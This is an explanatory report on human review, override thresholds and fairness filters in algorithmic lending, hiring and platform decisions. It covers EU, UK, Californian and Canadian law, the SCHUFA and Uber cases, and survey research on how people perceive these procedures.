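# Human overrides and fairness filters in algorithmic decisions: what people accept and what puts the procedure at risk

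## How an algorithmic decision is made, and where people and fairness checks come in

In algorithmic decision-making, an organisation uses a computer procedure, often a statistical model, to decide or help decide how to treat a person. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen job applicants, employment services to allocate training, and benefit agencies to check claims. Some organisations let the algorithm decide the case, while others treat its output as advice to an official or a loan officer. Two kinds of rule limit what the algorithm can do alone. The first sets out when a person must review a case or may overrule the result. The second sets up checks that stop or change outcomes when they fall unequally on different groups.

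A "decision system" is an algorithm plus the cut-offs, staff and rules that turn its output into a decision about a person, the "affected person". Within this system, people choose the data, set the standard an applicant has to meet, tell staff when to step in and answer complaints. The computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that anyone assessing the harm has to look at this wider setting, because an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

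### One application, step by step

A hypothetical applicant for a personal loan fills in a form that asks for income, length of employment, time at the current address and whether the applicant rents or owns. These are typical inputs according to FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a manual for US bank examiners whose text dates from March 2007. The lender adds a credit report, which contains an error because the applicant's card company has not reported the card's credit limit. A scoring model may use the highest past balance as if it were the limit, so the applicant seems to be using nearly all the available credit and the score drops.

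Accurate data can also lead to unfair decisions. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a neutral-looking fact that stands in for something else, such as a person's ethnic group.

The model turns the data into a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. This applicant gets 200. Most scores do little more than rank people. Someone with 220 is more likely to repay than someone with 200, but the ranking alone does not tell the lender how many people at 200 will default. To estimate that, the lender has to compare scores with repayment records, a step called calibration. The FDIC gives the example of a bank whose standard chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, when five in 20 actually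 go bad. The ranking may still be right, but a bank that trusted the chart would lose far more than it planned for.

The algorithm then applies a cut-off, the score at which the recommended outcome changes. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the income from extra loans against the extra defaults. This is the first point at which human judgement enters the process, and the choice is made before the application arrives and applies to every applicant. This lender set its cut-off at 210, so the algorithm recommends refusal.

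Some lenders refuse loans automatically. European law treats a "solely automated decision", one without meaningful human involvement, as a separate category, which a commentary from ECGI, a corporate-governance research network, traces to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. At other lenders, a person reviews the case first. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, describe this process as a chain in which a person's recorded features lead to a prediction, the prediction leads to a recommendation, and an official considers the recommendation and decides what happens. The official may know things that the algorithm does not. For example, a loan officer might approve a loan because the applicant keeps large savings at the bank. But this discretion also allows prejudice about race or gender to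 affect the decision, and the official may not notice.

The algorithm's part in a loan decision is getting harder to separate from the loan officer's. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks now let AI both score borrowers and draft the loan memo, often without updating their own rules. An officer who works from such a memo is reviewing an AI recommendation using a summary that AI also drafted.

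Suppose the officer confirms the refusal. The lender then sends a notice that lists heavy use of existing credit among its reasons. The applicant knows the real card limit and appeals with a statement from the card company, and the lender rescores the file. Nobody at the lender had reason to doubt the figure, so the error comes to light only because the notice mentions credit use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data-protection authority, says more generally in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an explanation should be good enough for the person to understand, review and challenge the decision.

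An appeal lets a human review a decision, but it is a weaker check than review beforehand. It starts only if the affected person acts, and by then the decision has taken effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output causes harm.

### Referral, override and fairness filter

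A *referral* sends a case to a person because, under the organisation's rules, the algorithm should not decide it. Lenders often refer scores close to the cut-off, where a small error in the data can change the result. The *review band* is the range of scores in which a person decides instead of the algorithm. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US supervisor of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gives a band of 190 to 210 as an example.

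An *override* is a person's decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. Refusing someone who scored above the cut-off is a high-side override, and approving someone who scored below it is a low-side override. Referrals and overrides can occur separately. The officer who received the file at 200 and confirmed the refusal handled a referral without overriding anything. A branch manager who approves someone with a score of 150, when no rule had sent the file for review, makes an override without a referral.

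Some banks left every case inside the review band out of their override figures. The OCC called that inappropriate and told banks to count overrides from the top of the band. If that cut-off is 210, an approval at 200 is a low-side override, even though the rules sent the case to a person. The 1997 bulletin's terms remain the clearest available for describing what staff do to a score, even though the OCC withdrew the bulletin on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not cover generative AI (systems that write text) or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

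A *fairness filter* is a check that blocks, changes or flags outcomes when a measure of inequality between groups crosses a set limit. One common measure is the selection-rate ratio, which is the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual practice as computing one such number and comparing it with a fixed limit, such as the 0.8 that the "four-fifths rule" sets for this ratio.

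Filters can act at several points. An organisation can test the model before launch and adjust the data, the training or the cut-off once. It can monitor live decisions and raise an alarm. Or it can let the filter change live decisions, as in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024). Their "shield" sits between the recommendation and the final decision. For each person, it receives the group, the recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, then issues the decision. It does not receive income or work history. In their running example, a company in a bilingual country is hiring a customer service team, and the numbers of speakers of the two languages may not differ by more than 10% of the team's size. The shield reverses some of the hiring algorithm's recommendations where needed to stay within this limit, at the lowest expected cost.

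A fairness filter acts on live decisions because a model that is fair on average can still produce a run of decisions that favours one group. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Energy Shields for Fairness* that a one-off fix before launch takes no account of the decisions that follow. But with a filter, one person's outcome depends on who applied earlier. The reason for changing a decision then lies partly in the group totals, whereas an officer who overrides a score can give a reason from the applicant's own file.

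A system can also pass its fairness filter and still treat people unequally. Ferrara gives the example of a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the approval rates.

### Two meanings of "override threshold"

An "override threshold" can mean the point at which a case must go to a person. For a lender, that might be a score inside the review band or a loan above a certain size. The EDPS similarly suggests that a system handling welfare claims should alert an official, and hand over the case if necessary, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

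It can also mean the limit on how often staff may depart from the algorithm. In the model by Tschiatschek and colleagues, the official may change the recommendation in at most a fraction ε of all cases. If ε is 0.05, staff could change up to 50 decisions in every 1,000. The OCC likewise wanted each bank to have a policy on maximum override rates. Such a cap is meant to keep staff from undoing the policy that managers built into the cut-off. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off.

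Confusing the review of cases with the power to override them leads to bad rules. A lender could widen its review band, announce that people now decide more cases, and keep a tight cap on overrides. Its staff would read more files, but once they reached the cap, they would have to accept the algorithm's recommendation in every further case they reviewed.

### Acceptance and procedural risk

*Social acceptance* is how far the people affected and the wider public regard a way of making decisions as fair and legitimate. *Procedural risk* is the chance that a decision is unlawful, unjustifiable or impossible to correct because of how the organisation made it. Researchers can study acceptance through people's perceptions. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines the perceptions of people subject to decisions.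 Judging procedural risk requires examining files, error rates and what reviewers are able to change. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), an independent British report, opens by stating that societies need institutions that people regard as fair, and adds that the meaning of fairness is disputed.

Four cases show how the two can come together or apart. Three of them are invented.

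Human review can be both accepted and sound. For example, a credit union refers borderline applications to an officer who has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, which are the marks of *meaningful human involvement*. The officer changes some outcomes and records why, and members are content with the arrangement.

People may trust a human review that does little to catch errors. Suppose a lender tells every refused applicant that a loan officer has checked the file, but the officer has under a minute per file and has never changed a result. Applicants find the check reassuring, which fits earlier research, cited by Tschiatschek and colleagues, that found more trust in systems with a person in the loop. The EDPS warns that affected people may wrongly assume a human operator will catch any error. Its account of Polish job centres shows how review can become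 a formality. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Reviewers can also fail without such pressure because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about a similar problem, in which staff stop noticing mistakes because the model is right most of the time.

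People can resent a sound procedure. A lender might check its scores against repayment records every quarter, give true reasons and run an appeal desk that can reverse a refusal within a week, and many applicants would still hate the idea of being assessed by a machine. Their resentment may be a good reason to offer an interview, but it isn't evidence that any particular refusal was wrong.

England's 2020 school grading is a real case of a procedure that was both unsound and resented. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Students protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades within days. According to the EDPS, the procedural fault was that the external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. That would have been a fault even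 if every student had been happy with the result.

### The lending example

All the figures below are invented. A lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month from two groups, A and B, and its cut-off is 210.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 190 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 190 to 209 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 210 or above | 5,000 | 900 |
| All applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The chance of default falls as the score rises, and each kind of mistake has a price, as does a review.

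| Quantity | Value |
|---|---:|
| Chance of default at a score of 190 | 25% |
| Average chance of default from 190 to 209 | 20% |
| Chance of default at a score of 210 | 16.7% |
| Cost of approving someone who defaults | 5,000 |
| Cost of refusing someone who would repay | 1,000 |
| Cost of one human review | 300 |

The costs, which can be in any currency, are the lender's and exclude what a wrong refusal costs the applicant. A review band would naturally cover scores from 190 to 209. Without one, the algorithm recommends refusing everyone in that range.

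## When the law requires a person to decide

The lender in the example could save money by automatically refusing everyone below 190, without paying anyone to open the files. That would be 2,800 refusals a month. Whether the law allows this depends largely on where the applicants live.

In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, although its wording suggests a right that someone has to claim. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody invokes it.

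The court held that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. An organisation can check these conditions in that order. If any of them is missing, other data-protection rules still apply.

### Is there a decision?

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

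The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score could itself be an automated decision under the GDPR, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include a "measure", so the judges accepted that it could include a calculated probability. The bureau's scoring was plainly automated. The score also had a significant effect on applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

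The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

Having a person make the final decision therefore does not necessarily take an earlier automated step outside Article 22. If a bank's officers sign every refusal but almost always follow the credit bureau's score, the scoring is still covered. So the legal status of a bureau's scoring depends on how its customers use the scores. The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", and its only guide is the finding about "almost all cases".

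The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. That depended on whether a provision of German data-protection law authorised it. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulates how a score is used, not how it is produced.

The case is simpler when a lender calculates its own scores. The same organisation produces the score and refuses the loan, so the question is then what the loan officer contributes to the decision.

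The meaning of "decision" is still disputed. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch court document, a foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets it. If the foundation is right, the rule covers choices the platform makes on every trip, which are far more frequent than a lender's loan refusals.

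### Is it solely automated?

Under joint guidance that Europe's data-protection authorities issued in 2017, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click "confirm". A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's output and has no actual influence on the result, but not if the employee reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. When an organisation assesses the risks of the system, the authorities also expect it to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

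LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK written with the law firm Shoosmiths, uses much the same standard. It says review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a "token gesture". It also distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review before the decision can take a case out of the special rules altogether. Data-protection law can also require review, for example when someone asks for it after a machine has decided. If the algorithm refuses an applicant at a score of 150 and an officer opens the file only after a complaint, the applicant has still received a solely automated decision.

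The lender's review band is a better candidate for real human involvement, because an officer decides the cases of the 1,300 applicants who score from 190 to 209 each month. But the officer must be free to approve them. If the lender also caps overrides, any refusals in the band after staff reach the cap look solely automated under the 2017 standard, even though a person handled each one. To prove that reviewers have real influence the rest of the time, the lender needs evidence of what they do, not just a written rule.

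The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty interviews cannot show how common this mistake is across the economy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has a coordinated enforcement action on recruitment planned for 2027.

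### Is the effect legal or similarly significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The lender's 2,800 refusals therefore clearly qualify.

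Under the 2017 guidance, the significance of a decision depends on how far it changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the change lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Most targeted advertising does not affect people significantly enough for the rule to apply. Repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble may, because the same ad can harm one reader far more than another. Automated pricing can too, if the price is high enough to keep someone from buying.

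The wording of Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. An automatic approval leads to a loan contract, which is a legal effect, so on that wording the lender also needs a legal ground for its 5,900 automatic approvals each month. The ban applies whether or not anyone complains, though few successful applicants will.

### The exceptions and their price

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

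When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same three rights, along with measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, a right the court explained in a later case, C-203/22. An organisation may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with safeguards in both cases.

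The lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but the difficulty would be showing that automation is "necessary". Under the 2017 guidance, it is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Volume can matter, and the guidance gives the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically shortlist without software. At 300 per review, having a person check all 2,800 low-scoring applications would cost this lender 840,000 a month. That is a real burden, but reviewing 2,800 files is not impossible, and the guidance says of a related contract rule that efficiency alone does not prove necessity.

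Relying on consent is also difficult, because applicants need enough information to understand what they are agreeing to, and the lender needs another way to handle those who refuse.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. Under its draft, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision, which would remove the lender's main difficulty. For now the 2016 rule stands. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, lists Article 22 as in force in the EU.

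### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case about drivers' work, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States.

The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French regulator, on behalf of drivers who had lost access to their accounts. The official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives the number of drivers as 171. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had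 already led to two fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

The official summary dates the conduct from 2018 to 2022, although DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) starts it in 2020. The AP found that Uber's software deactivated accounts in two situations. It temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. It also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

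The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which is a separate breach, under Article 13. A company could commit this breach even where an exception allowed the automation. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has since stopped the violations.

The AP considered the effect significant because drivers lost income. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had no income through Uber "from one moment to the next", and that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. A suspension can therefore have a significant effect even if the company later lifts it.

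Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close such accounts without human review. It also said it had never automated a permanent deactivation for low ratings. DutchNews reports that Uber said it "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did, but this is a reporter's paraphrase and not enough to count as an admission.

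In *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, The Next Web expects the appeal to test the disagreement about permanent deactivations. Winning that point would not clear Uber, because the AP's findings also cover temporary suspensions. Reuters reported Uber's reply that those suspensions were short, which addresses how serious the effect was but not whether a person took part.

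Uber also calls the penalty disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds. The AP has not published a total that includes the fraud suspensions, so nobody outside the case can yet check Uber's argument. The AP based the fine on turnover rather than the number of drivers affected. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, below the legal maximum of 4%.

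Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision as of the board's summary of 8 October 2026. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers get their data is preparing a class action for compensation.

### The United Kingdom: automate first, review on request

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

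The three tests still apply. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the idea behind the 2017 guidance into the statute. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. Credit scoring is a standard example of profiling, so a British lender whose officers rely heavily on scores must take that reliance into account.

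Meeting the tests now has different consequences in the EU and the UK. In the EU, an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it may automate a significant decision. In the UK, it may usually go ahead if it provides the four safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of this as a shift to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

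If the example lender were British, it could therefore refuse all 2,800 low-scoring applicants by machine without having to argue that automation is necessary. Their protection would then depend on how many of them realise they can ask for a person to review the decision, and on what the reviewer does when asked.

Article 22B keeps stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health data. An organisation can use such data in a solely automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract requires the decision or a law requires or authorises it. The article also bans solely automated decisions when the organisation relies on Article 6(1)(ea), a legal basis that the Act created for listed public-interest purposes.

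Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular kind of review does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. This power could give organisations a certainty the EU lacks. It could also lower the standard without a new Act, if a minister declared a very light check to be enough.

Section 80 sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. For law enforcement, only adverse effects count. The police may also withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The standard for human involvement is much lower for the intelligence services. A decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, and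 an unused opportunity appears to be enough. A lender could not rely on an unused opportunity, because the test in Article 22A is involvement in taking the decision.

The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance on the new articles from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, the draft keeps the same order of questions: whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether a human is meaningfully involved.

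### California: "solely" and "primarily"

California has two sets of rules that take different approaches. The first, from the state's privacy agency, covers automated decision-making technology used for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

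A business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology and generally must let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Instead of automating, the business can involve a person before the decision. The rules affect consumer lending less than the list of subjects suggests, because the underlying privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers.

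The second set, Senate Bill 947, concerns discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and its duties start on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to the "unfocused notification requirements" it put on businesses that used even innocuous tools. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the new bill as well, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

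Under SB 947, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's summary in *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

In a hypothetical warehouse, software measures how fast workers pack and flags one of them for dismissal. If the flag triggers a dismissal letter, the warehouse has relied solely on the software and broken the law. If a manager receives the flag and has no other reason to dismiss the worker, the warehouse is relying primarily on the software, so somebody has to check the flag against the underlying data or other evidence. The check might reveal that the worker's scanner was broken for a week, in which case the flag is misleading and the warehouse may not act on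 it. If instead a supervisor has seen the worker drive a forklift dangerously, and the packing figures play only a minor part in the dismissal, the warehouse is relying neither solely nor primarily on the software, and the duty to corroborate should not arise.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employment law firm's analysis of the bill as the legislature passed it, explains that the reviewer can check the output using the data that produced it or other supporting information. The firm suggests personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employer may not rely on the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relies on the system to discipline or dismiss a worker must give the worker a notice that discloses this, confirms that a human reviewed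 the decision and names someone to contact.

Article 22 has no equivalent of "primarily". Once a European employer shows that a person had real influence, the article no longer applies, however heavily that person relied on the software. SB 947 does cover a manager who has full authority to disagree with the software but never looks for a reason to. The SCHUFA ruling addresses a similar problem with the words "draws strongly", but it treats the score as the decision and imposes no duty on the manager.

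Asking a reviewer to corroborate a dismissal has a weakness, because the reviewer may search for evidence that fits the decision, and a personnel file usually contains some. The ban on using incomplete or misleading output discourages this, though how much will depend on how the state's Labor Commissioner applies it.

The civil penalty is only $500 for a violation, but the commissioner can also seek a worker's reinstatement. The law covers public and private employers of any size. Some workers under a collective agreement are exempt if the agreement expressly waives the law and provides its own protection.

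### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness and systems for recruiting or managing workers.

The people overseeing the system need to be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

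Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A credit system that gave its overseers every control in the list could still refuse 2,800 applicants automatically. The system might comply with Article 14, but the lender would still need an exception under Article 22. When a lender's officers decide every case, Article 22 does not apply, but the lender must still comply with the AI Act if the scoring system is high-risk.

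An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 22 already applies, so a lender that waits for the AI Act before arranging human review may already be breaking the law.

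Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts the systems that federal departments use for administrative decisions into four levels of impact. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels a person must make the final decision. For each system, an official therefore determines in advance whether a person must decide, and applicants do not have to ask for one. This approach depends on an honest assessment of impact, because a department that rates its system one level too low can remove the person from every case the system handles.

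### The rules side by side

| Rule | What triggers human involvement | What the person must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Without an exception, a person must take part before the decision. Under the contract or consent exception, a person steps in on request. | Consider the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the result | 2018 |
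| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A request from someone who has received a significant, solely automated decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data. | Intervene in the decision when the person asks, and deal with any challenge to it | 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | Interpret and analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision; or hear an appeal, if the business offers one in place of an opt-out | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
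| California, SB 947 | Primary reliance on a system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The law bans sole reliance. | Corroborate the output with supporting information, and reject it if it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Monitor the system, interpret its output, and disregard, reverse or stop it where necessary | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
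| Canada's federal directive | A system at one of the two higher impact levels | Make the final decision | 2019 |

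## What the people affected accept

A lender can comply with every rule in the table above and still have applicants who think it treated them unfairly. Researchers have studied these perceptions mainly by asking people to judge human and algorithmic decisions. In personnel decisions, such as hiring, people on average react worse to algorithms. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness and trust, and with less interest in working for the organisation. The size of the reaction depended on how people interacted with the algorithm and how much of the decision it made.

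### How researchers measure acceptance

The usual method is the vignette experiment, in which participants read a short invented case, such as a bank refusing a loan, and rate the procedure, often from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Researchers randomly assign each participant a version of the case, so they can attribute a difference in average ratings to the wording they changed. A factorial survey is a vignette experiment that varies several features at once, in every combination. It can separate the effect of a human reviewer from that of a right to appeal, for example.

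Interviews and workshops are better at bringing out people's reasons. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit that arranges small loans, about what fairness should mean when its website recommends loans to lenders. The employees knew the borrowers' concerns from their work, but no borrowers took part.

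All these methods have gaps. People who read a vignette have nothing at stake and know only what the text tells them, so they are rating a description of a procedure. Participants are also mostly Western, as Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey design for students in Bangladesh. A low rating may also have little to do with the algorithm. Participants in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) on average considered hiring and bail decisions unfair as a whole. A rating for an algorithm is therefore hard to interpret without a rating for the people it would replace.

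### Procedural justice

The rating scales come from older research on how people react to courts, police and employers. Researchers mainly found that people care about how an authority reaches a decision, not only what it decides. People who think a procedure is fair tend to accept even a bad result more readily, which psychologists call the fair process effect. The psychologist Tom Tyler linked people's belief that a procedure is fair to whether they see an authority as legitimate and obey the law.

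*Procedural justice* is the fairness of the way a decision comes about. Researchers judge it by several criteria:

- voice: the person can put their side of the case
- consistency: the same standards apply to everyone
- accuracy: the decision rests on correct and relevant information
- correctability: there is a way to reverse a mistake
- respect: the organisation treats the person with dignity

Many researchers classify respect separately, as interpersonal justice. They also distinguish informational justice, which concerns explanations, and distributive justice, which concerns the result.

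The applicant who scored 200 because of a missing card limit was treated consistently, since the cut-off of 210 applied to everyone, but the decision was not accurate. The appeal gave the applicant a way to have the error corrected and some voice, though only after the refusal. A phone call from an officer before the decision would have allowed more voice but perhaps less consistency, because a persuasive applicant might do better than a shy one with the same finances.

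### How much human involvement people want

For *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about three public decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. The researchers varied who made the decision, and participants rated the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning how any case turned out.

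| Who decides | All three | Policing | School admission | Refugee matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A person, without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's estimate and always makes their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes makes their own analysis | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| An algorithm that no person can override | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

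People liked the combination of an algorithm and a fully engaged person best, and the algorithm alone least. The differences are small, though. The effect size *r* (0.1 is conventionally small) is 0.155 for the widest gap in the "all three" column and 0.068 for the gap between a person alone and an algorithm alone. Every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. Overall, scores did not differ significantly between a person working alone and one who usually follows the algorithm.

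Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. They expected a fully engaged person with an algorithm to be the most accurate, which accounts for a considerable part of that procedure's lead over a person alone. Expected accuracy does not explain the dislike of the algorithm alone, which participants rated less fair than a person even though they expected it to be about as accurate.

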